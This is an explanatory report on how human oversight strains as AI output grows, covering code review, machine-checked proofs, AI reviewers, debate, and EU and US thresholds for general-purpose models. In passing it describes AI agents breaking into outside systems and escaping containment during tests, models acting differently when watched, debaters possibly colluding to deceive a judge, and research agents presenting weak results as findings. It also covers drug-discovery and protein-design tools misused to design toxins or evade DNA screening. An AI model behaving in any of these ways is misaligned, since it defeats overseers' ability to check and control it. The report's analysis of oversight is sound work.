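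The index may not stay useful for long. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and on 20 November Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. By then, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Any agreement to slow down would need such figures from every participant. A company could keep its public releases slow while its internal models advanced quickly, and outsiders could not tell without access like METR's.

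## When there is more AI work than people can check

Researchers at Anthropic now try far more experiments because AI writes the code. Someone still has to decide whether the code works and whether the results mean anything. When AI work grows faster than the number of people who can judge it, those people have to look at each piece less closely or leave more of the checking to software, and one software company did both.

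### Code review at a software company

At most software companies, a programmer proposes a change to the product by submitting a "pull request". A colleague reads the change and may comment on it. Once the colleague approves it, the programmer merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of how much each developer used AI tools.

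Many things changed at the company during those months, so simply comparing early and late output would not isolate the effect of AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI, then adjusted for the change among other developers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while those other developers go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is 26/22, an increase of about 18%.

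Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably does not account for all of the increase, since the study's main estimate is that it raises a given developer's output 1.46-fold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

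The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the kind of review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
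| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 after it. If the shares in the table refer to the same months, the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but these figures are much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and a security weakness can go unnoticed for years. The number of reverts per developer also rose, by an estimated 1.4 times, and their share fell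 only because other pull requests increased more.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. But in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

He and colleagues warn that pull requests are only a rough measure of productivity and that developers chose when to start using AI. The average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. More importantly for supervision, the company's chosen measure indicated success but did not show that people were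 reading less of the code.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians have a better automatic check than programmers do. If they write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a small program can confirm that every step follows from the rules and from results already proved. The check works the same way regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone understands it. A reader who trusts the program only has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, which saves a lot of work when the proof is long.

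The theorem as written still has to match what its author meant. For convenience, Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so Lean accepts a proof that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, because *x* = 0 does. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics. Someone who forgot to exclude zero would have a valid proof of the wrong claim, and a similar mistake is much harder to spot among the long definitions of a research problem.

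The written paper may also differ from the Lean proof, as happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be right, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians would read in the paper to learn why it is true.

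A dispute about another famous problem is over which theorem was proved. In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a simplified form of the theories behind particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. After a group of physicists released the Lean code, a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the code proves only "weak existence". Under the official statement of the problem, weak existence counts as a solution only if the author also proves further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its point about checking is fair. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem OpenAI announced.

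### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. They form 372 groups because some contain alternative proofs or consequences of the same result, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each group has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

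OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

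Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

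Seven weeks after the release, mathematicians had still not checked the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his work, but he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. This is a risk for him because work that builds on an unchecked result can fail if that result is wrong, as two of the withdrawn manuscripts did. By contrast, researchers verified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which was written in Lean, within about a week of its announcement.

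A single reader who spent one working week on each of the 216 results without a Lean proof would need more than four years. Specialists in different fields could share the work and finish much sooner, but few people can judge the hardest results in any one field. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Reviewers could then have concentrated on whether the theorems were correctly stated and worth knowing.

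Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company says it tried about 4,000. Suppose the model solved 340 of them and produced a wrong proof for each of the other 3,660. Even if OpenAI's screening caught 99% of the wrong proofs, about 37 would get through, and roughly one in ten of the published results would be wrong. The real share could be much lower if the model usually reports failure instead of producing a wrong proof, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the failures.

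### Research papers

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked researchers to judge AI agents' work on questions they had studied themselves. The team took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review conference submissions.

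The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. METR found a similar weakness on tasks that call for judgment.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were still working, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents made poor use of this feedback. They mostly added caveats and continued as before, and both stopped with more than half of their credit for AI models unspent.

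The study covers only two papers, and the authors knew AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results, but the study did not test the stronger models released from late July onwards.

Reviews this thorough take experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Ordinary peer review is quicker but unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company that wanted good publicity could exploit this by submitting many worthless papers and mentioning only the ones that were accepted. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰).

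Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful work, but that this no longer makes sense now that AI can produce such prose on demand. He proposes that they mostly ignore the writing. OpenAI's manuscripts also support this proposal, because a badly written proof can be correct. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

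### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks one. Researchers hope that each side will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. They often use a weaker AI model to stand in for a human judge.

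*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. Each model has an Elo rating for general capability and separate ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater. The difference between the judge's rating and the debaters' gives the judge's chance of success, just as a difference in ratings gives a model's expected share of wins in the GDPval variant.

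If general capability helped both sides of a game equally, an overseer who started level and then fell 400 points behind would succeed only 9% of the time. In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The predicted success rate for these debates is higher, at 51.7% with a 400-point gap in general capability, and it falls as the gap widens.

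A judge guessing at random between two answers would be right half the time, so 51.7% is poor protection by itself. More encouragingly, the debaters gained nothing from being more capable, so better judges could in principle keep up. On another set of questions, however, judges hardly improved with capability either. The model also assumes that the debaters really compete, but capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adds that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters are trained with the judge's verdicts, and its experiments did not include this training.

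A newer experiment, reported in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), comes closer to the work of a real supervisor. Forty-five scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct, so a human panel would have gained a good deal from them. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46% of the human panel's criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Adding more AI reviewers therefore brings fewer new criticisms than adding more people, and the AI reviewers may all miss the same faults.

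### Is checking easier than doing?

Optimists reply that checking work is often much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but they can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. A laboratory can check a structure predicted by AlphaFold without knowing how the network arrived at it, and Lean can check a proof that took a model days to find.

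The advantage is greatest when one piece of evidence is enough to prove the claim. If an AI reviewer says a program crashes on a certain input, a programmer can run it and see. Confirming that a program has no security flaws is far harder, because no single run can show it. Similarly, when a proof isn't written in Lean, a reader can often confirm an error quickly once someone has pointed it out, but has to follow every step to rule errors out. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

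AI help is therefore more useful for finding faults than for confirming that work is sound. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that at two conferences that tried AI feedback, 35% of theory-paper authors found gaps in their own work that took more than an hour to fix. Authors can judge each reported gap for themselves, but they learn much less when an AI reviewer finds nothing.

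People can fall behind on checking even when it is easier than doing the work. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person needs to produce it, so one checker can keep up with ten workers. If AI then doubles each worker's output, half of the work goes unchecked, even though each piece is as easy to check as before. The optimistic reply compares checking with doing the work by hand, but the checker's workload depends on how fast AI does the work. Lean avoids this problem because a computer checks the proofs, though a person still has to check what the theorem means.

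### Checking a sample

People who cannot check everything can check a random sample. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of work and a supervisor examines 200 of them. If 5% are faulty, the supervisor will find about ten faults and can estimate the overall quality well. But if only one piece is faulty, and it would cause a disaster, the supervisor has an 80% chance of missing it. Random samples therefore suit work in which mistakes are common and minor. When mistakes are rare and serious, a supervisor should sort the work by how much harm it could do and read all of the most dangerous part.

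Both methods assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Checks also have to come in time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI identified them as the intruders only days later. Such a delay matters more with a break-in, which can't be undone, than with the three faulty manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew a day after publishing them, with little harm done.

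## Laws and proposals that treat general systems differently from narrow ones

Laws can require developers to make some checks before anything goes wrong, but legislators must first decide which systems need them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly classifies systems by use. Software that sorts job applicants or scores credit is "high-risk" because of its purpose, even if it can do little else. The main duties for its providers start in December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

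General-purpose models are the exception, because their developers have duties before anyone knows how customers will use the models. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a jet engine that can go into many aircraft, civilian or military.

### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act does not say how many tasks make a wide range, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that no precise list of tasks is feasible,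 a difficulty Morris and colleagues also had with their grid.

The Commission therefore presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission emphasises language because it thinks a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

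By a common rule of thumb, a language model's training computation is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had far more parameters but trained on only about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³. It would therefore meet the criterion, although it dates from 2020 and could not reliably add five-digit numbers. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but raised it because most models between the two figures were academic research projects.

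The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. With the same 17 trillion tokens, a model would need about 100 billion parameters to reach that threshold. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the most advanced models', so the standard rises as the best models improve. A developer can therefore argue that its model no longer belongs in the category because others have overtaken it, although the Commission can reject the argument or designate the model on other grounds. A relative standard is an odd way to define a danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer after a better one comes out.

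### A frontier model, AlphaFold and a transcription program

GPT-6 Astra is easy to classify. If each of the 100,000 GPUs used to train it did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a modest assumption for current hardware, together they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

AlphaFold 2 meets neither condition. Google DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, each with a peak speed of about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, so training took at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations. It produces protein structures, not language. The Commission's guidelines do not mention AlphaFold, but they exclude a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems, even if its training used 10²⁴ operations.

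Under the Commission's guidelines, computing power affects only the initial presumption about whether a model is general-purpose, and the range of tasks it can do decides the question. For example, a program that only transcribes speech, trained with 10²⁴ operations, meets the criterion because it generates text and exceeds the threshold of 10²³. The Commission says it is still not general-purpose because it does only one kind of task. An unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³ operations.

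| System | EU category | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | general-purpose, with systemic risk | notify the Commission within two weeks; keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from attack |
| AlphaFold 2 | not general-purpose | none from this category; a medical product that used it could be high-risk |
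| Large transcription program | not general-purpose | depends on use, for example in a court or a medical device |

The developer of a general-purpose model between the two thresholds has only the duties on documentation, information, copyright and training content. The developer of a model like Astra also has to tell the Commission about it, sometimes before training ends, but does not need approval to release it.

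### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

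Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them a simple way to show they comply with the AI Act. Meta has not signed it, and Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that have not signed must show compliance in other ways.

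The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. One set covered safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. His firm represents such developers, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

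In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, in which their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) more accurately describes such requests as a step that can come before a formal investigation.

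It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the exclusion in Article 3(63) supports this reading. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. For models that a company later sells, the Commission's guidelines offer a stronger argument that the Act applies, because they count everything from the start of the main training run as part of one model's lifecycle. The official's reading also has a practical weakness, since rules that apply only after a model escapes can be used to punish an escape but not to require precautions against the first one.

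### The California and New York thresholds

Two American states have also passed laws that use both generality and computing power to determine which models they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach.

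| | EU, systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | more than 10²⁵ | more than 10²⁶ | more than 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue | no condition | over $500 million for the main duties | over $500 million for the main duties |
| Time to report a serious incident | without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
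| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

At the speed assumed for Astra's training, 100,000 GPUs would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations. The American threshold therefore still applies to the largest models, but not to many that the EU covers. The revenue condition exempts small companies, even if they build very capable models. American fines are tiny for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so these laws depend more on publicity than on punishment.

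California's law does more than the EU's to address models that a company has not released. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This matters when a company's unreleased models are more capable than the ones it sells, as METR found at Anthropic.

### Computing power as a stand-in for generality

Legislators chose computing power mainly because developers can estimate it early and fairly easily. A company has to book the hardware before it trains a large model, so a regulator can learn of the model before there is anything to test. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Computing power is also related to ability, since average error at predicting text falls predictably as computation grows. But the Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy", and two developments are making it a less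 reliable one.

The first is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released up to 2023 that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is below the EU threshold. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, but even the slowest rate cuts the requirement by more than two-thirds in two years.

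At the same time, companies spend more on each new generation, so a growing number of models pass the 10²⁵ threshold without being among the best. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high to catch a particular dangerous ability and too low to pick out the most advanced models. Article 51, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to keep up with technology. It would help to decide first which purpose the threshold serves, because the first calls for lowering it and the second for raising it.

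The second development is that models run for longer on each answer. A reasoning model can write 50,000 tokens of working where an older one wrote 500. That takes about 100 times the computation per answer, and none of it counts towards the training threshold. The software around a model also affects its performance. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, which left the model's training computation unchanged.

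Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The EU guidelines do not count the computation used to train the large model, but they do count the computation used to generate private training examples with it. A distilled model could therefore have much of the large model's ability while staying below the threshold. New York's legislators noticed this problem, and the bill they first passed in 2025 also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

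The thresholds still work reasonably well as a first filter, because a developer whose model is wrongly flagged faces some paperwork and can argue its case. They are much less suitable for deciding that a model needs no attention. The Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk, and may base this on test results, but its small staff would first have to find the model.

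### The case for building narrow tools

These laws accept that companies will build general systems and add duties for doing so. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, does not want companies to build the most powerful ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold has only the intelligence and a self-driving car has mainly the autonomy, so neither could run a company, copy itself to other computers or talk an engineer out of switching it off.

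Each of the three properties takes away a different means of control. People can stop a system that waits for instructions by not giving any, anticipate most of what a narrow system might do, and outwit a weak one. They could do none of these things with a system that had all three properties. Aguirre concludes that people should build "tool AI", which has at most two of the three in full.

He would enforce this partly by capping computation, at about 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ a second for running a system. The EU threshold ignores the computation used to run a system, which the second cap would limit. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for harm even without proof of negligence, with lighter rules for narrower or more passive tools. The caps depend on the same imperfect proxy as the EU threshold, though, and they would have to keep falling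 as training becomes more efficient.

Demis Hassabis, the head of a leading AI laboratory, has expressed some sympathy for putting narrow tools first. In an April 2026 podcast quoted by the French technology site Clubic, he said that if the choice had been his, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". He said commercial competition after ChatGPT's release in 2022 had made that impossible. He regretted the order of events but did not propose stopping at narrow tools, and his company broke up the AlphaFold team a few months later.

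### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun and sits on the EU's scientific panel, favors AI that is general but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data. Another would work out the probability of an answer using all the plausible theories, weighted by how well the data support them.

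Such a system could help scientists, and it could also check what an AI agent is about to do:

*p*(harm | action) = Σ *p*(theory | data) × *p*(harm | theory, action)

Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power grid. One theory of how the grid works has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% chance of a blackout. A rival theory has a 10% probability and implies a 20% chance. The overall chance of a blackout is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. If the operators allow at most 1%, the check blocks the change. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would have allowed it, because that theory implies a risk of just 0.1%.

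The proposal requires accurate probabilities, which people can check directly only where they eventually learn the outcome. It is hard to see how anyone would verify a forecast about a kind of disaster that has never happened. Someone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out the answers. Bengio's design removes the danger that the system pursues aims of its own, but its owners would still have to control who can use it, what users can ask, and what it is connected to.

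### Misuse of narrow biological tools

A narrow tool can be very dangerous if misused. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at a drug company changed their software to reward toxicity in candidate molecules instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted to be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, and making such a substance is much harder than designing it, but the program did not need broad capabilities or autonomy to find them.

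Biological design tools raise a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, mainly by looking for similarity to known ones. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins, intended to keep the originals' function. Some screening programs missed many of these versions. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful. AlphaFold's weakness with altered proteins suggests that some predictions of preserved function were wrong.

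Laws based on generality largely overlook specialised biological models. Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the EU's first threshold, but DNA is not one of the kinds of output the Commission counts. Researchers have used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. As a voluntary precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. An American executive order of 2023 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

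Supporters of narrow tools can fairly reply that this kind of misuse is easier to guard against because defenders know where to check for it. A person with a dangerous DNA design still has to get the DNA made, and suppliers can screen the order. A general agent might attack through software, money or persuasion, and no single checkpoint covers them all. This argument supports limiting how general AI systems are, provided that governments require the screening.

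### Agents that use tools, and tools that earn less

A general agent can also operate narrow tools. A language model that can use a browser could send a protein sequence to AlphaFold's server, read the confidence scores and change the sequence without human involvement. The combination has the agent's breadth and autonomy as well as AlphaFold's skill. Building more narrow tools would make such combinations more capable, so it improves safety only if people also limit the general agents or control which ones can reach the tools. Aguirre's proposal includes such limits, but Hassabis's remark does not.

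The commercial objection is probably the hardest to overcome. If a narrow tool costs $10 million to build and a general model costs $2 billion, the general model is cheaper once it replaces more than 200 narrow tools. It can also do thousands of small jobs that nobody would build a tool for. A company that held back on its own would lose customers to its rivals, and calls to slow development face the same difficulty. Aguirre proposes using liability to change these incentives, since a developer that had to pay for all the harm its general system caused might find narrow tools more profitable. That could work for harms that courts can trace to a system, but it would do less about a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

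Some jobs may need breadth anyway. An accountant's assistant, for example, has to understand badly written emails as well as tax law. Zhu's finding that general ability largely predicts results on benchmarks of professional work is consistent with this. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that a specialised system does better with the same resources, and AlphaFold is their best example. Zhu compared only general language models, so the results don't show which view is right.

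### How to find out whether narrower is easier to supervise

Much of the case for narrow tools rests on the belief that people can supervise them more easily. AlphaFold fits that belief, but its task was also unusually easy to score. To separate the two, researchers could have three systems do the same job, such as checking insurance claims:

- a model built only for that job
- a general model that the operator restricts to it, with no access to other tools
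- the same general model with its usual tools and permissions

The researchers would choose versions that do the job equally well, so that a difference in skill could not explain the result. They would plant the same number of faults in each system's work and give supervisors equal time to find them. They would also ask developers to predict each system's failures, then repair one fault and test whether anything else had changed. The narrow model would be easier to supervise if people found more of its faults, predicted its failures better and repaired it with fewer side effects.

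The comparison between the first two systems matters most, because businesses commonly restrict a general model instead of building a narrow one. If both were equally easy to supervise, limiting permissions would be enough and there would be little reason to give up general models. But they may not be. Betley and colleagues' work with GPT-4o suggests that a general model with a narrow job can still have a general model's faults. An insurer might never notice those faults while the restrictions held.

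Records from actual use would also help. The EU already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and similar information about many narrow systems should become available once the rules for high-risk uses apply. A fair comparison would need to account for how many people use each system and how much damage a mistake can do, since a narrow tool with few reported incidents may be well supervised or may just have had few users.
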